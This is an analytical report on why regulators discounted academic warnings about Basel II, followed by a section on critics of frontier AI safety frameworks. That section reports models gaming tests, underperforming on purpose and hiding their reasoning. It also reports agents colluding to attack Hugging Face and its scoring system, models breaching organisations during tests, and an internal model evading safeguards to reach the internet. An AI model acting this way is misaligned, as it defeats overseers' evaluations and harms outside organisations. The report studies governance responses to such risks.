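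The IIF kept pressing its case in private, and in February 2000 it published a report on how robust the models were. According to Lall, who interviewed the Committee's chairman, William McDonough, every member had accepted the IIF's view by mid-2000. An officer of an association of small American banks told Lall that when his members got involved, the modelling approach was "already set in stone".

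The academics held their conference in May 2001, almost a year after the members had agreed. If Lall is right, that was too late to stop banks from using their own credit models, however good the academics' arguments were. He does not discuss their response.

His best example of influence is the treatment of securities that banks make out of loans, a subject the academics missed. The 1999 outline gave these securities a risk weight of 20% if they were rated AAA, or $1.60 of capital for every $100. Banks and their trade associations called the weights excessive, and by 2004 a bank using the IRB approach could apply a weight of only 7%, or $0.56. The Committee made these cuts even though it had warned in October 2002 that loan sales could become a way around the rules.

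Other research found that banks had less success. *Transnational regulatory capture* (Young, 2012) drew on archives and interviews with participants, and concluded that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Committee but often failed to turn it into influence. The influence they did have sometimes made the rules stricter. Young's doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), had compared lobbying campaigns in five countries and at the international level. It found that campaigns were much less likely to succeed when businesses disagreed with one another, and that no single condition was enough for success.

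The political scientist Roman Goldbach counted how many of each group's proposals ended up in Basel II. Large international banks succeeded with 17 of their 43 proposals (40%), compared with 62% for the Basel Committee and 50% for American regulators. These figures are compatible with Lall's account, because the count gives a minor definition the same weight as the use of banks' own models, and because a lobby may ask for more than it expects to get.

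National regulators tended to side with their largest banks. In *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022) collected the positions of regulators from five countries on 30 issues in Basel II and Basel III, only eight of them from Basel II. Their data came largely from leaks to the trade magazine Risk.net. They scored how strongly each country's largest bank opposed each rule, and each extra step of opposition made its regulator about 30 percentage points more likely to oppose the rule too. Small banks' views made no clear difference. But in 83 of the 119 cases in which the largest bank opposed a rule, its regulator did not. That number may be too high, because the economists counted a regulator as not opposed if they found no report of its position.

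The ten warnings allow a more direct test, since some of them suited large banks and others did not.

| What large banks wanted | Warnings | Did the rules move the way the academics wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| A change in the same direction | Operational risk needs no capital; requirements will amplify the business cycle; more disclosure can do harm | Part of the way for the first two; on disclosure, the Committee shortened the list of items to publish but left the warning unanswered |
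| To keep the rule | VaR ignores extreme losses; VaR rules deepen crashes; banks will exploit the rules | No, in all three cases |
| Divided, or no clear interest | Credit ratings; models of operational risk; uneven supervision; shortage of supervisors | Part of the way for the last two |

The outcome is broadly consistent with industry influence. Bankers had their own reasons to dislike capital requirements that rise and fall with the business cycle, and Kashyap and Stein had first estimated those swings as consultants to Deutsche Bank. When the Basel Committee flattened the risk-weight curve, it cited industry feedback rather than the business cycle.

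However, operational risk shows the limits of the banks' influence. As Goldbach notes, the charge in the United States would have applied to banks but not to the securities firms that competed with them. American banks therefore had good reason to fight it, but they still ended up with a charge, with a target three fifths of the original. *Response to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Consultation Paper (CP3)* (2003) objected that nobody could estimate operational risk to a one-in-1,000-year standard. The Committee kept the standard, even though this objection also suited the banks.

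Lall's theory also does not easily explain why some groups that objected late still won concessions. Small firms complained after the January 2001 draft and had a concession by July 2002. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association objected to a new charge for credit derivatives in the same consultation that the academics responded to, and the Committee dropped the charge in September 2001.

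Daniel Tarullo, a law professor who joined the Federal Reserve Board in 2009, wrote another account in *Banking on Basel* (2008). Lall places him among scholars who saw Basel II as a negotiation on two levels, where officials had to agree with one another and also satisfy interests at home. Lall objects that Basel II satisfied only large banks and was too technical for legislators to check. That may be true of most countries, but it is too strong for the United States, where Congress held hearings on the impact study and regulators limited the fall in capital and exempted small banks from the models. Tarullo's approach explains these changes better than Lall's.

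Industry influence therefore explains how banks' own credit models entered Basel II, and probably why the Committee did not change the rules that banks liked, but it cannot explain why officials insisted on a charge for operational risk that banks did not want.

### Mandate

The Basel Committee worked to keep individual banks sound, and nobody had the job of watching the system as a whole. Baker (2017) writes in *Political Economy and the Paradoxes of Macroprudential Regulation* that before 2008 few economists and even fewer financial policymakers thought in terms of systemic risk. Baker (2020) adds in *Tower of Contrarian Thinking* that officials in rich countries largely believed low inflation and good risk management by financial firms were enough to prevent a crisis.

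But officials had known about system-wide risk for a long time. The first recorded use of the word "macroprudential" was at a Basel Committee meeting in June 1979, when the chairman, Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, described how problems at single banks could become problems for the whole system. In his slides for ODI's *Book Launch Taming the Cycles of Finance*, the sociologist Matthias Thiemann reports that a group of central bankers had developed the idea since the 1970s, and that the Committee held it back throughout the 1980s and 1990s. The Committee's first aim for Basel II was to promote "safety and soundness in the financial system", so its members took a narrow view of their task by choice.

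A narrow mandate did not decide the outcome, because the academics' warnings about single banks had less effect than the others. The Committee discounted the warnings about VaR and extreme losses, credit ratings, operational risk models and gaming, all of which concern whether one bank's capital matches its risks. Of the three that clearly concern the whole system, it discounted those about forced selling and disclosure and partly addressed the one about the business cycle.

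The Basel Committee's mandate matters most in explaining why the warning about forced selling had so little effect. To judge that warning, officials needed to know how many banks were near their limits and what those banks would sell at the same time, but the Committee asked each bank to test itself alone. The Committee on the Global Financial System, which had considered combining banks' stress tests in 2000, could study the question but not write capital rules. Spain's central bank both supervised banks and monitored the economy, and by 2000 it had adopted a rule to counter the lending cycle. One country is weak evidence, but it suggests that having both responsibilities made a difference.

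### Shared belief in measuring risk

Many officials, bankers and academics agreed that banks should quantify their risks and that capital requirements should be based on those measurements. Ryozo Himino (2004), then the Committee's secretary general, praised Basel II as a "common language" that would help supervisors, banks and markets talk about risk and think ahead. In Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, a reviewer of Baker's work describes the old approach as relying on efficient markets and on banks' ability to assess their own risks.

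Officials did not fully trust the models. In 1996 the Basel Committee published a list of the weaknesses of value-at-risk (VaR) models and multiplied their results by three when setting capital requirements. Its members believed that measuring risk, even badly, would lead to better measurement, so proof that a model was poor gave them a reason to ask for a better one.

The clearest example is operational risk. The Committee conceded that estimates would be imprecise but kept the capital charge, partly to make banks work harder at measuring the risk. Banks could design their own models, but they would have benefited more from having no charge.

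Regulators also held to this belief despite contrary evidence about VaR. The International Monetary Fund wrote in December 1998 that VaR models paid "insufficient attention" to extreme market events. Lall reports that Bankers Trust, an American bank, lost more than its one-day 99% VaR on five days in a single quarter around that time. If the model had been accurate and each day's losses independent of the others, this would happen in about one quarter in 2,000. Yet according to Lall, nobody on the Committee questioned the continued use of VaR models when it drafted its first outline of Basel II in early 1999.

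The critics partly shared the regulators' belief in tying capital to risk. The seven academics welcomed capital ratios that followed risk more closely, and Kashyap and Stein wanted to keep the risk-sensitive curve but move it up and down. Officials could therefore take their objections as advice on how to carry out the principle.

It is hard to tell whether officials believed in the models or wanted to please banks, because either motive would have led them to praise the models. Operational risk is the best evidence for belief, because there the two motives would have led to different decisions. The credit models are evidence that officials wanted to please banks, because staff at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve doubted those models in 1998 and the IIF spent the next two years persuading the Committee.

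### Concepts without numbers

The academic response raised conceptual objections while the Committee's staff were adjusting formulas. The changes that respondents obtained were mostly numerical, such as a lower scaling factor or a 12% target in place of 20%. Banks gave the Committee figures in the 2001 impact study for what the draft would cost them, but the academics had no figure for the damage that a wave of forced selling would do, and nobody could have put their warning into a risk-weight table.

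Thiemann's research shows how much work is needed before a regulator can use such a warning. Regulators have to collect data, find an indicator and choose the level at which they will act. Central banks strongly supported macroprudential ideas after 2008, but they still needed years to do this. One result, Growth at Risk, links easy financial conditions today to the risk of weak growth three years later. Economists first circulated it in 2016, eight years after Lehman Brothers failed. Britain has built it into its stress tests, but the United States does not use it. The seven academics who wrote their response to Basel II in about two weeks could not have produced anything comparable.

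This explains little about the other warnings, though. Expected shortfall was a precise formula that banks could compute from data they already had. Two researchers who worked on it wrote to the same consultation, but the Committee did not finalise the switch to expected shortfall until 2016. In 2004, Kashyap and Stein gave illustrative confidence levels for good and bad times, and Goodhart and Segoviano supplied simulations using real loan data. None of this changed the final text, although the 2004 work came only months before the Committee finished.

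The academics' objection to operational risk models needed no new theory either, since a supervisor could check it with simple arithmetic.

### Sunk cost and timetable

The Committee had been working on Basel II for three years when the academics wrote their warnings, and banks were already spending money on new systems. Lall argues that by then it had become too expensive for regulators or banks to abandon internal ratings. When five large developing countries complained at a closed meeting in Cape Town in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process", according to an International Monetary Fund observer.

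The Committee had enough time to act on the academics' warnings. *The Global Implementation of Basel II*, a paper for the G-24 group of developing countries, describes how the deadlines became more flexible. The Committee had three more years to consider the academics' response and used them mainly to adjust the formulas.

Early objections did not always succeed. Bank of England and Federal Reserve economists raised doubts about internal ratings in 1998, before the Committee had drafted anything, but the Committee adopted the ratings anyway. Small firms and the derivatives industry objected in 2001 and got what they wanted within about a year. The Committee could meet their requests by changing a number or removing a new charge, but the academics' main objections would have required it to reconsider the use of banks' models.

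The critics also objected to VaR models, which the Committee had accepted even earlier, in 1996. By 2001, banks and supervisors had spent five years building systems and tests around them. The Committee was replacing the credit rules at the time, and it could avoid a fight with the banks by leaving the market-risk rule unchanged.

Sunk cost is therefore a good explanation of why VaR and the IRB approach survived after 2001, but it does not explain why the Committee first adopted them. It also does not explain the rules on operational risk, which had no capital charge of its own before Basel II.

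### Good times

Greenspan said in May 2002 that supervisors struggle to urge restraint during an expansion, because they lack figures to support their case until it is too late. In January 2009, a Basel Committee member from the FDIC, the American deposit insurer, told Lall that the Committee had cut capital requirements for banks' trading too far, but that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks".

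The Committee considered the academics' response during difficult economic years, however. It had begun its review in 1998, the year after the Asian financial crisis started. The United States had a recession in 2001, Argentina defaulted that December, and share prices in rich countries kept falling into 2003. But no large bank in a country on the Committee had recently set off a general crisis, so these events did not lead supervisors to lose confidence in banks' own risk models.

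Lall notes that the Committee made no change to Basel II until G20 leaders called for one in November 2008. It then tightened the trading rules in July 2009, and that September the G20 asked for higher capital, a leverage ratio and limits on short-term funding. Growth returned in 2010 and public pressure weakened. The Committee set the leverage ratio at 3%, which allowed a bank to own assets worth 33 times its top-quality capital, and planned to make it binding no earlier than 2018.

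The explanation accounts better for when a warning can succeed than for why officials discounted it. In early 1999, officials ignored flaws in VaR that the Russian default and the near-failure of Long-Term Capital Management had exposed only months before. Bad times seem to have helped critics only when the losses were large enough to involve politicians.

### Disagreement among experts

Regulators received conflicting advice, so they could reasonably keep to their existing plan. Roger Ferguson of the Federal Reserve and the finance professor Philippe Jorion disagreed with the academic critics about forced selling, and neither side had good data. Estimates of how much required capital would rise in a recession also varied enormously.

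Disagreement among experts was not decisive, because the Committee did not act most readily where they agreed. Almost nobody denied that VaR ignores the size of losses beyond its threshold, yet the Committee left that point unanswered. Few people defended an estimate of operational risk at the one-in-1,000-year level. One critic, who had discussed the subject with many academics and actuaries over four years, told the Committee in 2003 that in their opinion no distribution fitted the data. The critic was arguing a case and may have talked mostly to people who agreed, but the bankers who told the Committee that modelling was possible also had an interest in the outcome. The Committee partly met only a few warnings, and one of them was the warning about the business cycle, where experts disagreed with the most evidence on both sides.

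Disagreement did help officials to dismiss the warning about forced selling, because they could quote respected economists. It explains little about the others.

### The warnings from inside the Bank for International Settlements

Several of these explanations depend on the critics having been outsiders who arrived late, lacked personal contacts and wrote like academics. The staff of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, had contacts in every central bank and dealt regularly with the Committee. Some of them shared the academics' main concern, so their experience can be used to test these explanations.

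Andrew Crockett, general manager of the BIS, argued in a September 2000 speech that an action sensible for one bank can be harmful when all banks take it. If every bank lends less in a recession, for example, their borrowers become weaker. He thought supervisors who tried to prevent every failure were attempting too much and achieving too little, and that they should instead limit the damage that financial distress does to the economy. The BIS economist Claudio Borio and several colleagues developed these ideas in papers over the following years, with data on how risks build up in booms.

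Andrew Baker, who interviewed BIS staff and central bankers and saw some of the bank's confidential archives, found that important technical committees and some national supervisors, especially in the United States, did not accept significant parts of the ideas between 2000 and 2008. He describes the BIS style as "measured contrarianism", which means challenging the consensus with cautious language and careful data to avoid being dismissed as a Cassandra. The academics had ended their introduction by telling the Committee to reconsider before it was too late, but the insiders' gentler tone got no better result.

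Baker's account of far-sighted staff whom regulators ignored deserves some caution. It may flatter the BIS, and it appeared in a book about the institution whose editors included Borio and Hyun Song Shin, one of the seven academics. Baker also does not cite individual documents for his archive material. But the Committee said in October 2002 that it could not sensibly write changes over the cycle into its rules, which is consistent with his account.

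The insiders' failure suggests that the academics would not have persuaded regulators even with better access or better manners. Timing may still have mattered, because Crockett spoke a few months after the Committee's members had agreed to use internal ratings. Not all the insiders opposed Basel II, since people could accept the theory of system-wide risk and still support the rules. In 2003 Crockett defended the requirements against the charge that they would force banks to sell, arguing that they were only minimums.

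Access to the Committee was also less useful because its members decide unanimously. Haselmann and colleagues report that the Committee has never taken a vote. A critic therefore needed at least one member willing to hold up the agreement, and BIS staff had no seat. The FDIC had a seat, but when it doubted the models enough to act, it used American law to keep a leverage ratio in the United States.

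After the crisis, working groups for the G20 drew on the insiders' papers, and the countercyclical buffer in Basel III comes from the same line of thought. Baker, in *The Bankers’ Paradox*, calls the change an "insiders' coup d'etat" and gives a prominent role to the LSE, which policymakers had named to him. Thiemann thinks Baker overrates the BIS economists' authority and underrates the practical work that followed. Thiemann also argues that the buffer was the only concrete macroprudential measure Basel III introduced immediately, and that it entered the negotiations at the last possible moment. In both accounts, the academics' ideas reached the rules through central bankers, seven or more years after the consultation.

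### Which explanations are enough together

No single explanation fits all six discounted warnings. A combination of four comes close.

| Discounted warning | Most likely reasons |
|---|---|
| VaR ignores extreme losses | Banks had won the use of VaR in 1996, changing it would have reopened a finished rule, and officials valued models as a spur to better risk management |
| Banks will exploit the rules | The members had agreed on banks' own ratings by mid-2000, after lobbying, and expected supervisors to catch abuses |
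| VaR rules deepen crashes | No official body had both the duty to measure forced selling and the power to change capital rules |
| Banks cannot model operational risk | Officials believed that a charge would make banks measure it better |
| Credit ratings are unreliable | The Committee had no workable substitute for banks without models of their own |
| More disclosure can make a crisis worse | Officials believed in market discipline, and the academics had not shown that the proposed disclosures would do harm |

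The first four outcomes follow from a shared belief in measuring risk, early influence by large banks, the difficulty of reopening decisions and a mandate that made nobody responsible for forced selling. For credit risk, the order matters. Officials first wanted capital to follow risk more closely, the banks then persuaded them that banks' own ratings could achieve this, and by 2001 the decision would have been hard to reverse. Without the IIF's lobbying, doubts at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve might well have kept internal ratings out of the accord for some years.

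The last two warnings, on ratings and disclosure, had little effect because the Committee could reasonably disagree with them. It tried to do without ratings in 2014 but brought them back a year later, and the academics' case on disclosure was incomplete.

Good economic times and the lack of figures made the warnings easier to discount, but they were probably decisive only for the warning about forced selling, where both mattered. Disagreement among experts mainly gave regulators a convenient reply.

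The evidence for this ranking has a serious gap. Patricia Jackson, who represented the Bank of England on the Committee, told Lall that it kept no public record of who attended its meetings, what they discussed or whom they consulted, so published accounts rely heavily on interviews. Lall conducted his between November 2008 and February 2010, when Basel II was discredited and participants had reason to blame others. The official who said that it was hard to go against the banks came from the FDIC, the agency that could most easily claim to have been right.

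The working papers of the Committee's market-risk and operational-risk groups from 2001 and 2002 would help most in explaining why the warnings had so little effect. If members compared VaR with expected shortfall and rejected the change as too costly for banks, industry influence deserves more weight than this report gives it. If they never discussed it, habit and the sense that the rule was already finished are better explanations. The papers might also show whether anyone on the Committee put the academics' response on an agenda.

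## How critics of frontier AI safety frameworks have been heard

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer says which capabilities would be dangerous in its most advanced models, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The developer also explains how it will test for these capabilities and which safeguards it will add if a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by 2025. The developer writes the framework, runs most of the tests, judges the results and can revise the text when it likes. Anthropic had published eight versions by the end of May 2026, four of them in the three months from 24 February.

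Critics have attacked frontier AI safety frameworks since they first appeared. Their objections have had the same four outcomes as those the academics raised with the Basel Committee, from unanswered to met, although here the company being criticized usually makes the decision.

### The first objections, in 2023

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, helped to develop the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy as one that states what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. METR thought good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

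A month later Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, posted a much harsher assessment, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). He argued that the policies lacked basic components of risk management that other industries use, understated the danger, and let developers oversell what they were doing. He expected them to do more harm than good by default. He suggested renaming them "Voluntary Safety Commitments", because he did not think a company could call its scaling responsible if it could not rule out a 1% risk of human extinction.

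Supporters agreed with part of this. One wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary policies could not replace regulation, but that Anthropic's policy made a pause more likely if protections were not ready in time. An Anthropic researcher went further in *RSPs are pauses done right*, arguing that these policies were concrete while campaigners for a pause in AI development had no coherent proposal. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether a developer would keep a promise to stop when stopping became expensive.

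### Thresholds and risk tolerance

SaferAI later turned its objections into a scoring system. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for its policy before the February 2026 rewrite.

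| What SaferAI looked for | Result for the twelve developers |
|---|---|
| The probability and severity of harm the developer will accept | None states both |
| A process for finding unknown kinds of risk | Nine score 0%, the others at most 10% |
| Measurable targets for safeguards against misuse | None scores above 10% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports | All score 0% |
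| An executive in charge of risk | Eight score 0% |
| Internal audit of risk management | Seven score 0% |

The total scores deserve some caution. SaferAI rated developers against its own criteria, so a low score partly reflects how far a developer is from SaferAI's recommendations. The study covers what developers wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. Other raters also reach different results. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the published policy, gave them 5% and 20%. The findings on individual criteria are more reliable because SaferAI published the passages behind each score.

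The oldest complaint about the frameworks is that their thresholds are vague. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) identified six measurement problems in the policies. In many frameworks, the developer promises to act when a model gives "meaningful uplift" to an attacker, without saying how much uplift is meaningful. Suppose a model raises beginners' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task from 10% to 15%. One developer could treat this as crossing the threshold and another could carry on, and nobody could show that either had broken its policy.

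Thresholds can be more precise. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is met when an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, two of its earlier models, takes a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. Google DeepMind's wording has become less precise. Its second framework mentioned doubling the pace of progress seen between 2020 and 2024, and its third replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

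The missing risk tolerance matters more, because thresholds should follow from it. Aviation regulators, for example, want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers give at most the size of the harm. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, refers to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain kinds of attack, and OpenAI refers to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Neither gives an acceptable probability, so a company could comply whether it accepted a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of such an event.

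### Developers as their own judges

OpenAI's framework makes the company's leadership responsible for all final decisions, including which remaining risks to accept, though its board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, another executive, made these decisions. Anthropic also promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that the company had tested a safeguard and written a report on it without assessing whether the safeguard worked.

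Much of the testing still took place inside the companies in late 2026, Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Developers have good reasons to test their own models, since they can find and fix problems during training, but critics object when nobody else can check the result.

### Freedom to revise, and to relax when others do

Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions from the two companies that updated their frameworks during the study. In February 2025 xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. In August it said only that it might give them unredacted copies of its publications. Google DeepMind's third framework replaced the names of the councils that oversee safety with "appropriate governance function". Neither company published a list of changes with reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether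 the companies had learned something or lowered their standards. Because the companies weakened these commitments without explanation while SaferAI and others were asking for stronger ones, the criticism counts as unanswered on the four-way scale.

Several frameworks also tie a developer's duties to what its competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds to that from competitors' models. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the company could lower its safeguards if a rival had a similarly dangerous model without them, but then had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

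The reasoning behind these clauses is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second model with the same weakness adds little risk. But a third developer can then point to the first two, and so on, until safeguards are weak everywhere even though no company made a large change. Stelling and colleagues cite researchers who fear this collective decline. They also cite the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which answers that fixed thresholds would penalise careful companies if careless ones went ahead.

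### Tests that models recognise, and agents that cooperate

Under these frameworks, strict safeguards usually begin when a test shows a dangerous capability. A model that performs badly on purpose, or behaves well only while under test, may therefore never trigger them. Developers no longer dispute this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors*, Anthropic told investors in 2026 that models might realise they were being evaluated and change their behaviour, and that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until after release. Kumari reports that Anthropic also argued, in research published in November, that single-question tests may not reveal how a model behaves over a long conversation.

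Some developers have hoped to catch deception by reading the reasoning that models write before they act. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites an Axios report in which unnamed sources said that some advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations. This account is hard to verify. If it is accurate, the frameworks offer little other protection, because safeguards against loss of control had a median score of 6% in the SaferAI study, the lowest of any kind of safeguard.

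A related weakness is that frameworks mostly set thresholds for what one model can do, while companies now run many copies of a model as agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents can divide up work, share discoveries and copy one another's bad behaviour, so a test of one agent may reveal little about how a thousand would behave together. Critics of the frameworks seem to have written much less about this than about vague thresholds or self-assessment, at least until agents attacked a real company together in July 2026.

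### The case for flexibility

Developers reply that they wrote the first frameworks before anyone knew how to measure these risks. After more than two years with its policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. A company that commits early to a precise threshold may end up defending a bad test, and may be tempted to read the evidence in whatever way avoids the consequence it promised.

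The argument that uncertainty about AI explains the weaknesses of safety frameworks is strong for some criticisms and weak for others. SaferAI scored an imaginary developer that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion. This developer scored only 39% for analysing risk, which suggests that nobody yet has good methods. It scored 75% for governance, against a median of 20%. Banking and aviation have had board committees, auditors and risk officers for decades, so uncertainty about AI does not explain why developers lack them. SaferAI describes the gap in risk analysis as a possible problem of innovation and the gap in governance as one of adoption.

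Flexibility is also more useful to a company that is learning from its framework than to a government that relies on the text. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million if they violate it. A regulator can enforce "we will" much more easily than "we may consider", so precise wording exposes a developer to more legal risk.

### The EU Code of Practice

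The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how they can comply. Independent experts led the drafting of the code in four working groups. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on AI risk, was one of the chairs, so people worried about AI had a direct part in writing the code. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups could comment.

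Developers objected strongly to early versions of the AI Code of Practice. *Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025 by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, reported that Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobby paper. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported the groups' conclusion that technology companies had "structural advantages" in the process and had weakened the rules. The article also reported that the American government had written to the European Commission to oppose the Code.

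Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, saw the drafting differently, complaining that it had gone off track early and ignored what the Act's negotiators had agreed. Corporate Europe Observatory is not neutral either, since it campaigns against corporate lobbying. A rule that became weaker after companies complained did not necessarily change because of those complaints, especially as the chairs of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had invited written comments from everyone taking part.

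The complaints about access grew more specific as the deadline approached. In early June, Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory and another group were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The groups alleged that consultancies helping the Commission with the Code had conflicts of interest. At the end of the month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access in the final stage, after nearly 1,000 participants had worked through the formal process.

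The experts delivered the final Code in July, two months late, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Developers who sign it must give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria and have their riskiest models tested by independent outsiders. There are exceptions to the testing requirement, such as for a model as safe as one already tested. Meta refused to sign the Code.

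On the four-way scale, the criticism that developers set and judge their own standards was partly met. The Code lets a public authority see the frameworks and gives it some basis for rejecting a bad one, but developers still write them and run most of the tests. The complaint about access looks unanswered, since the process did not visibly change between the June protests and the final text.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

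The most important promise in Anthropic's original policy was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version without the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

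Anthropic defended this by arguing that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If one careful company stopped while others continued, it said in a passage quoted in Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026), "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also said that the industry had not reached the agreement on risks that the company had hoped for in 2023. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* adds that the company blamed stronger competition and the lack of effective regulation.

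The argument depends on three assumptions that outsiders can question. The first, that competitors would probably carry on, is plausible. The second is that Anthropic's models are safer than theirs, and the company is not an impartial judge of that. The third is that a pause by a leading developer would do little to change what governments and rivals do. Nobody knew whether this was true, because no leading developer had tried a long pause. The policy's early supporters had valued the pledge partly as an example for others, and the rewrite weakened that example.

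Many people who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its word, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some of them concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth much. Campos had warned in 2023 that companies could oversell these policies, and Anthropic's rewrite of its policy is good but not conclusive evidence that he was right, since there is no public evidence that the company had reached the point at which the old policy would have required a pause.

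Other parts of the new version moved closer to the critics' position. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and a procedure for outside review. The reports should appear every three to six months and cover the company's total risk, including risk that rivals' models also create. But as *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out, Anthropic promised only to "work towards" full outside review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research institute in the field, and the SaferAI study could both discuss the company's reasons at length because Anthropic, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, had published them.

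The demand that a developer bind itself to stop was therefore answered and rejected. It returned in November, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a "MisAnthropic Statement" that called Anthropic unsafe and its pursuit of power reckless. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the signatories, among them the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, objected to the dropped pledge and included both supporters and opponents of faster AI development. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent names and had no immediate reply from the company.

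Six days later there were more than 1,000, according to the Center's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The share sale went ahead and raised a record sum of more than $81 billion.

### The incidents of July to September 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September an internal OpenAI model got past its safeguards and reached the internet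 without permission.

In the July attack, the agents worked together to target the scoring system, which combined two of the weaknesses that frameworks handle worst. The attack also happened before the agents were released, so a framework that requires safeguards only when a company is about to launch a product would not have covered it.

Developers responded with their own restrictions. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. In November it published a new safety framework that covers a model's whole life cycle, according to the Chinese news report *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (凤凰网, 2026).

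Anthropic's main response came in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* says the evaluators would see systems and internal risk assessments, investigate incidents, and publish their findings, subject only to limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. The proposal comes close to the promise of non-interference on which all twelve developers had scored zero.

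Anthropic committed to the plan at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. In October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, which reported in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* also reports that Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

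So the criticism that developers judge themselves was partly met. Evaluators can now look inside at least one leading company and tell the public what they find, but they cannot stop a launch or a training run. Anthropic can also end the arrangement, because no law requires it. The developers have still not defined when a model is too capable to deploy, Business Standard notes. There is also no agreed way to decide whether a model is safe enough to help train its successor.

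The incidents probably did more than the critics to bring about these changes. When a researcher left Anthropic in early September and accused it of "gambling with our lives", the company replied that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards and pointed to its scaling policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Within days, Amodei called for more prudence than the industry had shown.

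### The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier"

Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. In July 2026 employees of AI developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up.

The similar wording does not prove that the letter persuaded him. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, and cited the attack on Hugging Face, which happened the same month as the letter. Employees' support may still have made it easier for him to slow down, because an AI company depends on a few researchers who could work elsewhere.

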